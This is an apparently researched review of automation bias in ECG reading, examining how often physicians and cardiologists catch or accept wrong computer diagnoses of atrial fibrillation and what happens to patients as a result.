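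Veritas was right on 80.2% of the 500, and the physicians' final readings were right on 90.0%. When Veritas was wrong, the physicians were right 62% of the time (95% confidence interval 52% to 71%).

Veritas misread about 99 ECGs, and the physicians left about 38 of those errors in place. But about 50 of the final readings were wrong, so the physicians must have introduced the other 12 or so errors by changing correct readings. That is about 3% of the 401 ECGs that Veritas had read correctly. The overread halved the number of errors, and the physicians had introduced about a quarter of those that remained. In the formula for the final error rate, e is therefore about 20%, c is 62% and s is 3%.

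With the same c and s, an overread would do more harm than good if the machine were wrong on fewer than about 5% of ECGs. That threshold is probably too high for ECGs in general, because the researchers chose tracings on which at least one program reported atrial fibrillation. Physicians are unlikely to spoil as many as 3% of the correct readings on ordinary, regular tracings.

Cardiologs correctly interpreted 90% of the ECGs that Veritas had misread. Most of those tracings therefore contained enough information for a correct diagnosis, although a physician working without a printout might not have made that diagnosis.

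### What happened to the patients

In the Swedish study, the most common drug treatment resulting from a false label was a blood thinner, given to 12 patients. One patient received a beta-blocker and one received digoxin, both of which slow the heart. Physicians sent ten patients to an emergency department and five to an outpatient clinic for internal medicine. They referred one for cardioversion, a procedure to restore a normal rhythm, usually with an electric shock. They also made nine referrals for further tests, including five for ultrasound scans of the heart. Lindow and colleagues counted these consequences only when they found no other reason for them in the chart.

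According to their charts, none of the 12 patients on blood thinners had a major bleed, but this is weak evidence that the treatment was safe for them. Lindow and colleagues cite a rate of 2.9 to 4.3 major bleeds per 100 patients treated for a year. At that rate, 12 patients would have between 0.3 and 0.5 major bleeds in a year, so the most likely result was none. These patients took on the risk of bleeding without the protection from stroke that would have justified it.

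The American study found more harm. Bogun and colleagues reported that 39 patients received inappropriate treatment, including blood thinners and drugs to control the heart's rhythm, and that 90 had unnecessary tests. If all of these patients were among the 92 whose physicians had not corrected the machine, as the abstract implies, then 42% of the uncorrected errors led to wrong treatment and nearly all of them led to extra tests. The share treated is similar in Sweden, where physicians gave drugs to between 12 and 14 of the 36 patients whose false labels they had accepted. (The range allows for the possibility that one patient received more than one drug.)

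In Korea, Bae and colleagues found that some patients had inappropriate tests or treatment but none suffered serious consequences. The study included only 17 uncorrected errors, so a rare complication was unlikely to appear.

The correction rate alone is a poor guide to how many patients are harmed. The American physicians corrected a much larger share of the machine's errors than the Swedish physicians, yet about 36 of every 1,000 patients labeled with atrial fibrillation in the American study received wrong treatment, compared with 12 to 14 of every 1,000 in the Swedish study. The American software had given false labels to a much larger share of patients, so more errors led to wrong treatment even though physicians corrected three-quarters of them.

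### How a false diagnosis stays in the record

In 43 of the American patients, the false machine reading led to a final diagnosis of paroxysmal atrial fibrillation, the form that comes and goes. This diagnosis is hard to correct because patients with the paroxysmal form are expected to have normal ECGs between episodes. One normal ECG would reveal a problem with a diagnosis of constant fibrillation, but it gives a later physician no reason to doubt a paroxysmal one. To discover the mistake, someone has to reread the original ECG.

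Lindow and colleagues similarly warn that a diagnosis tends to "stick" to a patient and affect later care. The diagnosis can also make the next machine error more believable. If the software again reports atrial fibrillation in the same patient, the physician sees a printout that matches the chart and may not realize that the charted diagnosis came from the same software.

Sweden refers everyone who starts a blood thinner to a specialized anticoagulation service. Five of the 12 wrongly treated Swedish patients later received a correct diagnosis, either from that service or at another follow-up. Lindow and colleagues report no such correction for the other seven.

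### Errors that the chart reviews leave out

Bogun et al. and Lindow et al. collected only ECGs that the software had labeled as atrial fibrillation or flutter, so they could count commission errors but not omission errors. Omission errors can be at least as serious, because a patient whose fibrillation is missed may go without treatment that could prevent a stroke.

Missed cases may also be more common than false labels. Bae and colleagues, who looked for missed cases, found 119 of them and 98 false labels. If the Swedish software had missed fibrillation at the same rate, Kronoberg would have had about 127 missed cases alongside the 89 false labels. The two programs are different, so this is only a rough estimate of how many missed cases the Swedish study could have left out.

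A 2026 survey suggests that physicians often miss atrial fibrillation when the software does. In *Primary Care Physicians’ Interpretation of Smartwatch ECGs in Atrial Fibrillation*, 196 primary care physicians read smartwatch ECGs and recognized 74.2% of those that showed atrial fibrillation. The odds that a physician would misread one of these ECGs were 32 times as high when the automated reading was wrong. If a physician had a 10% chance of misreading an ECG with a correct automated reading, the chance with a wrong one would be about 78%. But physicians might have made some of these mistakes without seeing the automated reading, so the survey can't show that it caused them.

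The chart reviews also leave out the errors that physicians add. Lindow and colleagues looked up the physicians' interpretations only for the 89 false labels, so we don't know how often physicians rejected one of the 899 correct ones. If physicians had rejected just 5% of the correct labels, they would have removed a correct diagnosis from 45 patients, more than the 41 whose false diagnosis they corrected. At the 3% rate implied by Smith and colleagues' figures, the number would be 27.

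All three reviews rely on charts and have no comparison group of unaided readers, so they can't distinguish errors that readers took from the machine from errors they would have made anyway. Lindow and colleagues remark that several of the false labels were hard to detect. One of their examples shows an irregular rhythm with P waves so small that a physician reading without the computer could easily have missed them.

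### Why did the Swedish physicians correct fewer errors?

Lindow and colleagues suggest that the difference lies in the readers. They argue that primary care physicians need to know something about almost every field of medicine and can't be expected to be highly skilled at reading ECGs as well. They cite earlier research in which primary care residents read ECGs poorly and did not improve over time.

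The Swedish physicians may also have faced harder errors. A program that makes fewer obvious mistakes leaves mostly subtle ones for the physician to find, so better software could produce a lower correction rate. The American and Swedish results fit this explanation, since the American software was wrong about twice as often and physicians corrected more of its errors. The Korean results fit less well, because about 10% of the Korean software's fibrillation labels were false, close to the Swedish figure of 9%, but the correction rate was about 85%.

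That leaves skill as a plausible explanation, but the Korean rate includes corrections made with the help of repeat ECGs, and the three studies differ in their patients, software and denominators. A fair comparison would need physicians with different levels of training to read the same ECGs with the same wrong diagnoses printed on them.

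## Does expertise protect the reader from a wrong machine reading?

Expertise gives some protection, but the experiments don't show clearly how much. In the main experiment, doctors training in cardiology accepted 31% of the wrong diagnoses that researchers had attached to ECGs, and doctors training in other specialties accepted 42%. That difference could be due to chance, and neither group included a fully trained cardiologist.

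Expertise should reduce shared errors, because a skilled reader is less likely to make the machine's mistake unaided. It may also reduce inherited errors, if skilled readers are less willing to give up a correct opinion when the printout contradicts it.

### How well do physicians read ECGs unaided?

A 2020 systematic review by Cook and colleagues covered 78 studies with more than 10,000 participants. According to a summary by NEJM Journal Watch, average accuracy in reading ECGs was 42% for medical students, 56% for residents, 69% for practicing physicians, and 75% for cardiologists and cardiology trainees. Teaching raised the scores, but only to a median of 67%.

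The gaps between the groups are approximate, because the studies used different ECGs and a test written for cardiologists is probably harder than one for students. For the same reason, the cardiologists' 75% doesn't show that they read worse than software that gets 88% of hospital rhythms right. Researchers would have to test both on the same ECGs to compare them.

### General practitioners and software on the same ECGs

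*Accuracy of diagnosing atrial fibrillation on electrocardiogram by primary care practitioners* (Mant, Fitzmaurice and colleagues, 2007) tested general practitioners (GPs) on ECGs from SAFE, an English trial of screening for atrial fibrillation in people aged 65 or over. Without seeing the software's answer, the GPs judged whether each ECG showed atrial fibrillation or flutter. Two cardiologists, who did not see it either, supplied the reference standard and disagreed on only seven of 2,592 ECGs.

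For standard 12-lead ECGs, 42 GPs returned 1,454 readings, with most ECGs going to two practices. The GPs made 134 errors and the software made 26. More than half of the GPs' diagnoses of atrial fibrillation were wrong. (The count is a little generous to the software, because an ECG without fibrillation counted as correctly read even if the software gave no rhythm diagnosis.)

Because the GPs read blind, the results also show what would have happened under different rules for combining the two opinions:

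| Who decides | Cases of atrial fibrillation missed, out of 99 | False diagnoses, out of 1,355 |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 16 | 10 |
| GP alone | 20 | 114 |
| Diagnose if either does | 8 | 121 |
| Diagnose only if both do | 28 | 3 |

No way of combining the GP's blind opinion with the software's reading reduced the total number of errors below the software's own. Letting the GP only veto the software's diagnoses would remove seven false ones and 12 true ones. Letting the GP only add diagnoses would find eight missed cases and create 111 false ones. Mant and colleagues concluded that the software was not accurate enough to make up for the GPs' difficulty with ECGs, even when combined with a GP's interpretation.

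When the software was wrong, the GPs were right in 15 of 26 readings (58%) and made the same mistake in the other 11 (42%). Their error rate across all the ECGs was 9%, so the ECGs the software misread were much harder for them than the rest, as Hakacova and colleagues had found with other readers. The 42% is a rough figure because the software made few errors, and some were on ECGs that two GPs read.

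When the software was right, the GPs were wrong in 123 of 1,428 readings (8.6%). A GP who saw the machine reading but always trusted their own would correct 15 errors and add 123. In the formula for the final error rate, c is 58% and s is 8.6%. With those values, a reader improves on the machine only if the machine is wrong on more than 13% of ECGs, and here it was wrong on 1.8%.

A reader who is less accurate than the machine does better on average by deferring to it, so automation bias in such readers is hard to tell from good judgment. Their lower accuracy also means that their overreads can't be much of a safeguard, whether they defer or not.

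GPs varied widely in how well they could read an ECG. They found between 50% and 100% of the cases of atrial fibrillation and wrongly diagnosed it on between 0% and 44% of the other ECGs. Two of the 42 GPs did better than the software. Half of the practices had received a one-hour training session about three years earlier, but it made no significant difference to the GPs' accuracy.

### Do weaker readers defer to a better machine?

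In *Evaluation of general practitioners' single-lead electrocardiogram interpretation skills* (2020), Karregat, Himmelreich and colleagues sent Dutch GPs short cases with recordings from a handheld ECG device, and 457 GPs responded. The device's algorithm had correctly identified which recordings showed atrial fibrillation or flutter, and half of the cases included its answer.

Showing GPs the algorithm's answers, which were all correct, made no significant difference. They recognized 93.4% of the cases of atrial fibrillation or flutter with the algorithm's answer and 91.2% without it. Even with the answer, they diagnosed fibrillation or flutter in about 11% of the recordings that showed neither. Because the algorithm made no mistakes, the GPs' review could only add errors, and it added many. One possible reason is that the algorithm's only clear warning was "possible AF", and the GPs may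 not have taken its other outputs as ruling out fibrillation or flutter.

Junior hospital doctors showed the same resistance in an experiment by Goodacre, Webster and Morris (2001), *Do computer generated ECG reports improve interpretation by accident and emergency senior house officers?* Ten doctors in a British emergency department each read 50 ECGs, half of them with a machine reading. They made major errors on 18.4% of the ECGs with a machine reading and 22.4% of those without, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.13). The software made major errors on only two of the 50 ECGs (4%).

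If the doctors had copied the printout, their rate of major errors would have been about 4% instead of 18.4%. Accepting the software's mistakes can't explain most of the difference. Even if every doctor had seen and accepted both of the software's major errors, that would account for only 20 of the 46 major errors they made with a printout. At least 26 came from ECGs on which the software had made no major error.

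Less experienced readers accept some of the machine's errors and reject some of its correct answers because they lack the skill to tell them apart. In Tsai and colleagues' study, for example, residents still got 31.9% of the findings wrong when shown a correct machine reading.

### Thirty fellows in Brno

Novotny and colleagues ran the most direct test of expertise at the University Hospital Brno. They recruited 15 cardiology fellows and 15 fellows from other fields, such as haematology, oncology and gastroenterology. All of them worked shifts in the hospital's emergency department. Three experienced cardiologists agreed on the correct diagnoses for 100 ECGs, 23 of which showed life-threatening conditions.

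Each fellow read all 100 ECGs three times, four weeks apart, with no information about the patients. In one phase, the ECGs came with no diagnosis. In another, each came with a single proposed diagnosis, which was deliberately wrong half the time, and the fellows could confirm it or write their own. Half of the fellows did the phase without diagnoses first, and the other half did it second. In the last phase, all the fellows chose from four proposed diagnoses, one of which was correct.

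*Automation Bias and Interpreter Uncertainty when Reading 12-lead Electrocardiograms*, a 2018 conference talk about the same readings, supplies the accuracy figures in the lower half of this table:

| Single-proposal phase | Cardiology fellows | Other fellows |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with a correct proposal | 89.6% | 87.5% |
| Agreed with a wrong proposal | 30.7% | 42.3% |
| Read the ECG correctly, given a correct proposal | 84.9% | 86.4% |
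| Read the ECG correctly, given a wrong proposal | 41.7% | 27.4% |

Cardiology fellows and other fellows were about equally accurate when the computer's diagnosis was correct. When it was wrong, the cardiology fellows accepted it about a quarter less often than the others did.

Rejecting a wrong diagnosis is only half of a correction, because the reader still has to find the right one. The cardiology fellows rejected 69% of the wrong proposals but gave a fully correct reading on only 42% of those ECGs. The other fellows rejected 58% and were fully correct on 27%. So the correction rates are 42% and 27%, well below what the acceptance figures alone suggest. They would be somewhat higher if they included readings that the graders scored as "almost correct", with the main diagnosis right and minor details missing. (The two sets of figures also don't fit together exactly. A fellow who agreed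 with a correct proposal should have been right, but the cardiology fellows agreed with 89.6% of the correct proposals and were right on 84.9% of those ECGs.)

The difference in acceptance, 11.6 percentage points, was not statistically significant (p = 0.13). Each group's 750 readings of ECGs with wrong proposals came from only 15 people, so a few unusually trusting fellows could shift a group's average substantially. A p-value of 0.13 corresponds to a 95% confidence interval of roughly −4 to 27 points. Cardiology training might therefore make no difference to the acceptance of wrong proposals, or it might prevent more than half of it.

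Bond, Novotny and colleagues (2018), in *Automation bias in medicine*, concluded from this experiment that automation bias affects less expert physicians more. That is the more likely interpretation, but their paper analyzes the same 9,000 readings, so it adds no independent evidence that the difference is real.

### What the drops of 43% and 59% measure

Bond and colleagues report that accuracy fell by 43.20% for cardiology fellows and 58.95% for other fellows when the proposed diagnosis was wrong. Both figures are percentage-point differences between accuracy with a correct proposal and accuracy with a wrong one, so they do not measure the harm done by a wrong machine reading alone. In the talk's figures, cardiology fellows were accurate 84.86% of the time with a correct proposal and 41.66% with a wrong one.

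The drops are therefore differences between the fellows' accuracy with a correct proposal and their accuracy with a wrong one. They include both the harm from the wrong proposal and the loss of the correct one's help. To measure the harm alone, we need to compare the fellows' accuracy with a wrong proposal to their accuracy with no proposal.

Novotny and colleagues' statistical model allows a rough estimate. It gives odds ratios, each of which is the odds of a correct reading in one condition divided by the odds in a baseline condition. The ratios are 1.40 for unaided reading, 4.43 for four proposals and 10.87 for a correct proposal. The baseline must be a wrong proposal, because it is the only condition without a ratio.

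Averaged over both groups, the fellows correctly read 34.5% of the ECGs that had wrong proposals, which is odds of 0.53. Multiplying by 1.40 gives odds of 0.74, or about 42% correct without a proposal. The same method predicts 85% for correct proposals, almost exactly the average in the talk, so it seems to work well enough.

By this estimate, a wrong proposal lowered accuracy by about 8 points and a correct one raised it by about 43. Most of the reported drops therefore reflect how much the fellows gained from correct advice. The 8-point loss is close to the 8.4 points that Tsai and colleagues measured in residents who saw real software errors.

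The loss was small even though the fellows accepted wrong proposals 37% of the time on average, probably because most of those who accepted a wrong diagnosis would have misread the ECG anyway, often in some other way. Novotny and colleagues do not report how often unaided fellows made the same wrong diagnosis that the proposal later offered, so we can't tell how many acceptances were errors inherited from the machine and how many were errors the fellows would have shared with it anyway, or which kind cardiology training reduced.

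### Did the fellows know when they were wrong?

A reader who suspects a mistake can look again or ask a colleague, as some of the Swedish primary care physicians did. But physicians are unlikely to ask for help with ECGs they feel sure about.

The Brno fellows rated their confidence in each reading from 1 to 10. Without a proposal, correct readings averaged 7.95 among the cardiology fellows and 6.96 among the other fellows. A single proposal raised these averages to 8.17 and 7.36. Cardiology fellows were less confident in a correct reading when they had to overrule a wrong proposal, averaging 7.76 compared with 8.40 when the proposal matched their reading.

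The fellows' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. The correlation between the two ranged from 0.12 to 0.23 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one), depending on the group and the type of proposal. Bond and colleagues tried to predict whether a reading was correct from the fellow's confidence, age, experience and specialty. Their best model was right 64.67% of the time, only 6.56 percentage points better than always guessing the more common outcome. After adjusting for how each fellow used the confidence scale, they found that wrong proposals weakened the relationship further in both groups.

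Cardiology training did not solve this problem. The cardiology fellows were more confident than the others even in readings that the graders called "dangerously incorrect", such as ones that would leave a heart attack untreated. A hospital that relied on doctors to refer the ECGs they doubted would miss many errors, including some dangerous ones.

### Four proposals instead of one

The fellows did better in the phase with four proposals than in either other phase. Novotny and colleagues suggest that a single diagnosis anchors readers, while a choice of several makes them think more deliberately. They propose that ECG machines print more than one diagnosis.

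The experiment doesn't establish this. The correct diagnosis was always among the four, so the fellows had only to recognize it and could get a quarter right by guessing. Real software will sometimes leave the correct diagnosis off its list. All the fellows also did this phase last, after reading the same 100 ECGs twice. They had received no feedback, but some practice effect seems likely, and Novotny and colleagues accept that they can't exclude one.

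The odds ratio of 4.43 for this phase also overstates the benefit of showing readers four proposals, because it compares them with readers shown a single wrong one. Compared with unaided reading, the odds ratio is about 3.2, which corresponds to a rise in accuracy from 42% to about 70%.

The single proposals were wrong half the time, much more often than most ECG software is. If the fellows had reacted the same way to a program that was right 88% of the time, as Shah and Rubin's was on rhythm, they would have read about 79% of the ECGs correctly with a single proposal, compared with 70% with four. By these estimates, one proposal is better than four whenever it is right more than about 70% of the time. A list of alternatives might still help with the kinds of ECG that software often misreads, but Brno's results don't justify printing one on every tracing.

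### The evidence that machine readings help

On average, machine readings make physicians, including cardiologists, faster and more accurate. Brailer, Kroch and Pauly (1997), in *The impact of Computer-assisted Test Interpretation on Physician Decision Making*, had 22 cardiologists read 80 ECGs each. The ECGs were in clinically similar pairs, one with a machine reading and one without, so no cardiologist read the same tracing twice. With the machine reading, they took 28% less time and agreed significantly more with an expert benchmark.

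The cardiologists' rate of false positives did not rise, which is some evidence that cardiologists resist commission errors. Accepting many false statements from the machine should have raised the rate, unless the printout also led them to drop a similar number of false findings of their own. The result is weaker evidence about omission errors.

Primary care physicians benefited too. Hillson, Connelly and Liu (1995), in *The Effects of Computer-assisted Electrocardiographic Interpretation on Physicians' Diagnostic Decisions*, gave 40 of them in Minnesota ten written cases based on real visits, each with an ECG. Half of the physicians, chosen at random, also got machine readings. Those physicians agreed more often with the patients' actual diagnoses, especially in two cases where the diagnosis was uncommon and the machine reading included it. They also spent 15 seconds (25%) less on each ECG,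 which otherwise took about a minute.

But the physicians who saw the machine's readings were also more likely than those who had no printout to make the same wrong diagnoses as the machine. This is evidence that fully qualified doctors picked up errors from the machine.

*Impact of Computer-Interpreted ECGs on the Accuracy of Healthcare Professionals* (Kashou, Noseworthy and colleagues, 2023) is the largest of these experiments. Its 892 participants from several countries read 30 ECGs without machine readings, then read the same 30 in a new order with them. Accuracy rose by 15.1 percentage points and the time per ECG fell by 52 seconds. Medical students gained the most accuracy (19.9 points) and cardiology fellows the least (10.9), while primary care physicians gained 12.9. Average confidence rose by only 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 2.

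Everyone in this study read the ECGs first without the machine and then with it, so some of the improvement, and probably much of the time saved, may come from having seen the ECGs before. The ranking of the groups still makes sense, because people who know less have more to learn from a correct answer. It also agrees with the Brno results, where correct proposals brought the other fellows up to the cardiology fellows' level.

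Machine readings can improve physicians' accuracy on average and still do considerable harm on the ECGs that the machine gets wrong. In an invented example, a machine is right on 90% of ECGs, and its readings raise physicians' accuracy on those by 5 points but lower it by 40 points on the rest. Overall accuracy rises by half a point, and a study that reported only the average would not show the 40-point loss. Studies that find an average benefit are good reasons to print machine readings, but they don't show that physicians can be relied on to catch the machine's errors.

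### What kind of experience helps?

Experience with the particular kind of recording may matter more than years in practice. In *Primary Care Physicians’ Interpretation of Smartwatch ECGs in Atrial Fibrillation*, primary care physicians read 40 smartwatch ECGs, half of them with a wrong automated reading. Physicians with more years of clinical experience or more confidence were no less likely to misread atrial fibrillation, but those who were frequently exposed to such recordings had about half the odds of misreading it (odds ratio 0.45).

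Karregat and colleagues found no significant link between GPs' accuracy and the number of ECGs they interpreted each month. But their question covered ECGs in general, while the question in the smartwatch survey covered recordings of the same type as those in the test.

Experience with the particular diagnosis may also matter. Jortveit, Boskovic and colleagues (2024), in *High Diagnostic Accuracy of Long-Term Electrocardiogram Interpretation by General Practitioners*, asked 40 Norwegian GPs to assess ten long recordings from a chest patch, with the software's conclusions displayed. In one recording, 31 GPs accepted a false report of ventricular tachycardia, a fast and potentially dangerous rhythm that starts in the heart's lower chambers, but only seven accepted a false report of atrial fibrillation in another.

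The software probably caused many of those 31 errors. In each of the eight recordings where neither the software nor the cardiologists found ventricular tachycardia, no more than one GP reported it. The GPs were probably better at rejecting false atrial fibrillation because atrial fibrillation is common and they knew what it should look like. But there was only one recording of each mistake, and the false tachycardia may have been more convincing.

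If experience works this way, "expert" is too broad a category for deciding whose review is adequate. A GP who sees atrial fibrillation every week may be good at catching the machine's errors on that diagnosis but miss its errors on a rare arrhythmia.

### Most of these readers were trainees

There is little evidence on cardiologists because most of the experiments that isolated wrong machine readings tested doctors in training. Tsai and colleagues tested residents, as did Southern and Arnsten. The Brno cardiology fellows averaged 36 months' experience and the other fellows 28, so that experiment compared junior doctors in different specialties. Novotny and colleagues write that a similar study of fully trained consultants would be informative, but that a lack of staff made it impossible.

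Brailer and colleagues tested cardiologists, but their main results combine ECGs that the machine read correctly with ones it misread, so they don't show how cardiologists respond to a wrong reading. Hospital records don't show this either. Chiu and colleagues compared automated and final readings for 159,630 ECGs, but a physician's edit can correct an error or introduce one, so a difference between the two readings doesn't show which was right.

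A cardiologist with 20 years of practice would probably recognize more wrong diagnoses than a third-year fellow, and might accept far fewer than 31% of them. But the conditions in Brno made errors easier to catch than they are in a hospital. The fellows had no time limit, and because half of the proposals were wrong, they had good reason to distrust every one. A cardiologist working through a queue of reports uses a machine that is usually right, and so has less reason to look for mistakes.

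## Why did cardiologists correct fewer errors as overreaders than with their own patients?

Cardiologists corrected 94% of the false machine diagnoses of atrial fibrillation in their own patients, but only 72% when they overread ECGs for the official report. That was about the same as the 71% that physicians from other specialties, with much less training in ECGs, corrected in their own patients. A qualified reviewer who reviews many cases and isn't treating the patients may therefore be less accurate than their qualifications suggest.

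The figures come from Anh, Krishnan and Bogun (2006), *Accuracy of electrocardiogram interpretation by cardiologists in the setting of incorrect computer analysis*. They compared readers by role on the 442 ECGs that Bogun and colleagues had found falsely labeled as atrial fibrillation.

| Reader | Specialist training | Treats the patient | False labels corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiologist as primary reader | Yes | Yes | 94% |
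| Other physician as primary reader | No | Yes | 71% |
| Overreading cardiologist | Yes | Usually not | 72% |

Cardiologists left 28% of the false labels in place as overreaders, compared with 6% as primary readers. If overreaders reviewed all 442 ECGs, they left about 124 false diagnoses of atrial fibrillation in signed reports.

### Could the patients explain the gap?

Cardiologists were not randomly assigned to overread ECGs or to treat patients. They see different patients from other physicians, and the false labels on their own patients' ECGs may have been easier to spot. The overreaders may also have been different cardiologists from those who treated patients, with different skills.

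Easier ECGs can't explain the whole pattern, though. Primary readers corrected the machine in 76% of patients. Cardiologists among them corrected 94% and non-specialists 71%, which implies that cardiologists were the primary readers for about a fifth of patients. (This is a rough figure, because the 76% counts patients and the others may count ECGs.) Suppose the ECGs in that fifth were so easy that overreaders also corrected 94% of them. Overreaders corrected 72% overall, so they must have corrected only about 66% of the rest, compared with 71% for non-specialists. So on the same ECGs, overreading cardiologists did worse than the cardiologists who knew the patients, the non-specialists who knew the patients, or both.

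Chance is also unlikely to explain the gap of 22 percentage points, because a fifth of the sample is still 80 to 95 ECGs.

A bigger limitation is that the comparison included only false machine labels. A reader who distrusts all diagnoses of atrial fibrillation would do very well on these 442 ECGs, but would also remove correct diagnoses from some of the other 1,856 in the dataset. The 22-point advantage amounts to about 97 more corrections per 442 false labels. If cardiologists' rate of wrongly rejecting correct labels were about 5 percentage points higher as primary readers than as overreaders, the added errors would cancel those corrections.

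McLaren (2022), in an emergency medicine blog, cites the study as showing that overreading cardiologists who aren't involved in a patient's care are "more likely to accept the computer interpretation". They were more likely to accept the false labels in this dataset, but the study doesn't establish the same for correct labels or for other kinds of error, such as a missed heart attack. It also doesn't show that they accepted more false labels because they were uninvolved in the patient's care.

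### Knowing the patient

The primary reader can watch the patient's heart monitor or order another ECG, while the overreader often has only the tracing and the machine's draft. *The Effect of Computer Reported Clinical Information on the Cardiologist's Behavior* (Kwok, 1985) reports that cardiologists at LDS Hospital in Salt Lake City interpreted ECGs without the relevant information from the patients' charts, because searching a chart each time they read an ECG was impractical.

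Several experiments have tested how much a patient's history helps. In *Impact of a clinical scenario on accuracy of electrocardiogram interpretation*, Hatala, Norman and Brooks (1999) gave the same ten ECGs to 30 final-year medical students, 15 residents and 15 cardiologists. Each ECG came with either no history or a short one that suggested the correct diagnosis or the most plausible wrong one. A history suggesting the correct diagnosis raised accuracy by 4% to 12%, depending on training. A misleading one lowered it by 5% for cardiologists, 25% for residents and 19% for students.

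The largest of these gains is only about half the gap between cardiologists' performance as overreaders and with their own patients. The figures for cardiologists are also imprecise. Fifteen cardiologists each read ten ECGs, which makes 150 readings. If the three kinds of history were evenly spread, each kind had about 50 readings, so a 5% drop is two or three readings.

*The effect of clinical history on accuracy of electrocardiograph interpretation among doctors* (Cruz, Edwards and colleagues, 2012) found much larger effects in 132 emergency doctors in Sydney. Senior doctors scored 6.25 out of 10 without a history. A helpful history raised scores by 42%, which would take them to about 8.9, and a misleading one cut scores by 34%, to about 4.1. Seniority did not clearly protect doctors against misleading histories, perhaps because most of the senior doctors were still in specialist training.

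These scores may overstate how much a history helps someone read an ECG. The researchers wrote each helpful history to suggest the right answer, so a doctor could sometimes guess the diagnosis from the history alone. Real patients, like the Swedish ones who had come for routine visits, often have histories that don't suggest a diagnosis.

History also seems to help less with rhythms than with other diagnoses. In *Clinically contextualised ECG interpretation*, Viljoen, Millar and colleagues (2021) tested 176 students and residents in Cape Town with multiple-choice questions on 25 ECGs, then immediately repeated the test with a short case description for each ECG. The descriptions raised scores on the rhythm questions by only about three percentage points for senior students and residents, and not at all for junior students. They helped far more with conditions such as pericarditis, which residents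 recognized 68.5% of the time without a description and 94.4% with one.

Results for atrial fibrillation itself were mixed. When the heart rate was fast, residents' accuracy rose from 55.6% to 75.9% with the description, but both groups of students did slightly worse with it. When the rate was normal, residents improved from 87.0% to 94.4%, which could be chance. None of the participants were cardiologists, and the ECGs did show atrial fibrillation, whereas Anh and colleagues' readers had to recognize that it was absent.

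Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found in *Impact of automatic acquisition of key clinical information* that clinical information helped cardiologists only a little. Five cardiologists and 14 trainees in Tianjin read 50 difficult ECGs without clinical information, then read them again at least two weeks later with key facts that software had extracted from the patients' records. The cardiologists' accuracy rose from 46.8% to 51.2%, a difference that could be due to chance, while the trainees' rose from 24.3% to 30.9%.

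The cardiologists and the trainees both changed roughly a third of their correct answers to wrong ones. The cardiologists changed more on average (7.2 each, compared with 4.0), but they also started with about twice as many correct answers. The difference surprised Guo and colleagues, but it doesn't show that information confuses experts more than beginners.

Some of those changes were probably ordinary inconsistency. The same problem affects an older study that Guo and colleagues cite, in which three cardiologists interpreted 52 ECGs without clinical information and again three weeks later with a history. Their diagnosis changed for 14% of the ECGs, but rereading alone might produce that much change. When the two cardiologists in Kwok's study reread 25 ECGs with no new information, their diagnoses of old or recent heart attacks and enlarged heart chambers differed from their earlier ones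 by an average of 25% and 22.7%. The changed diagnoses in the older study also weren't necessarily better than the original ones.

With a printed label giving the patient's history, drugs and test results, those averages fell to 14.7% and 6.7%. The label made the cardiologists more consistent, but Kwok had no reference standard to show whether they were more often right, and did not study rhythm diagnoses. The labels also didn't always increase agreement between the two cardiologists. Each found 21 enlarged atria in 100 ECGs before seeing the labels, but afterwards one found 32 and the other 13.

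A chart can also mislead by repeating a false diagnosis that came from the machine. In Hatala and colleagues' experiment, misleading histories lowered cardiologists' accuracy by only 5%, but those histories did not come with a machine reading that agreed with them.

Cardiologists probably corrected more errors with their own patients partly because they knew more about them. The extra information that helped was most likely something a written history leaves out, such as a second recording or several hours on a monitor. It would be strong evidence against this explanation if overreaders with full access to the chart and the monitor still corrected only about 72% of false labels.

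### Being responsible for the treatment

Cardiologists may look harder at a tracing when the patient is their own, because if they accept a false diagnosis, they might have to prescribe a blood thinner and take responsibility for any bleeding. Overreaders usually never learn what happened to the patient.

The closest experiments come from outside medicine. In *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, students and commercial pilots flew simulated flights with automated aids. Those who felt accountable for how they used the automation were more likely to check it and made fewer errors. But people who feel accountable may be more careful in general, in which case making someone accountable would not necessarily make them check more.

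In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tried to make professional pilots accountable, but found no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who felt more accountable did perform better, though the researchers examined this only after the fact. (The pilot results in these two papers may come from the same experiment.) Imposed accountability did help in *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, where 52 undergraduates tried to tell friend from enemy in a simulated combat task. Students whose automated aid was right 60% of the time made more errors than those whose aid was right 80% of the time, but accountability removed the difference.

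Overreading cardiologists are already formally accountable because they sign the report. The pilot results suggest that this may do less to help them catch errors than feeling personally responsible for the patient, although the experiments did not involve reading ECGs.

Responsibility for a patient isn't enough without skill at reading ECGs. The non-specialists in Anh and colleagues' study were treating their own patients and still left 29% of the false labels uncorrected. The Swedish primary care physicians in *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* were also responsible for treatment, and they accepted nearly half. Responsibility may still help, because the same physicians might have done even worse with strangers' ECGs. A better test would have cardiologists read identical tracings but tell only some of them that their reading would decide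 the treatment. If both groups corrected the same share of errors, responsibility would be a poor explanation.

### Reading many ECGs quickly

Hospitals tend to give most of their overreads to a few physicians, who may have little time for each tracing. A cardiologist who glances at it could easily miss the tiny P waves that rule out atrial fibrillation. Machine readings also make cardiologists faster, which is useful when the reading is right but may leave them less time to notice an error.

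Reading many ECGs could also make a reader better, as frequent exposure to smartwatch recordings apparently did in *Primary Care Physicians’ Interpretation of Smartwatch ECGs in Atrial Fibrillation*. An overreader who sees thousands of ECGs a year gets far more practice than most primary readers, so high volume should reduce the correction rate only if haste or fatigue harms accuracy more than practice improves it.

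Cruz and colleagues' results offer limited evidence on fatigue. The doctors in their study had an hour to read three packs of ten ECGs, or two minutes per ECG, and got 53%, 53% and 50% right in the successive packs. The drop could be due to chance. But these doctors knew they were taking a test, and reading 30 ECGs in an hour may be very different from working through a long queue of reports at the end of a working day.

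To test whether volume and speed were causes, researchers could randomly place the same falsely labeled ECGs in long and short queues, with no time pressure in the short ones. If overreaders corrected as many in the long queues as in the short ones, volume and speed would be unlikely causes. Comparing the time overreaders spent on ECGs they did and didn't correct would be misleading, because typing a correction takes time.

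### Confirming a finished text

The overreader starts with a complete report. Signing it is quick, while correcting it means deleting a statement and choosing or typing another. The primary reader's situation is roughly the reverse, because accepting a new diagnosis of atrial fibrillation means considering blood thinners and further tests, while rejecting it may allow the visit to continue as planned.

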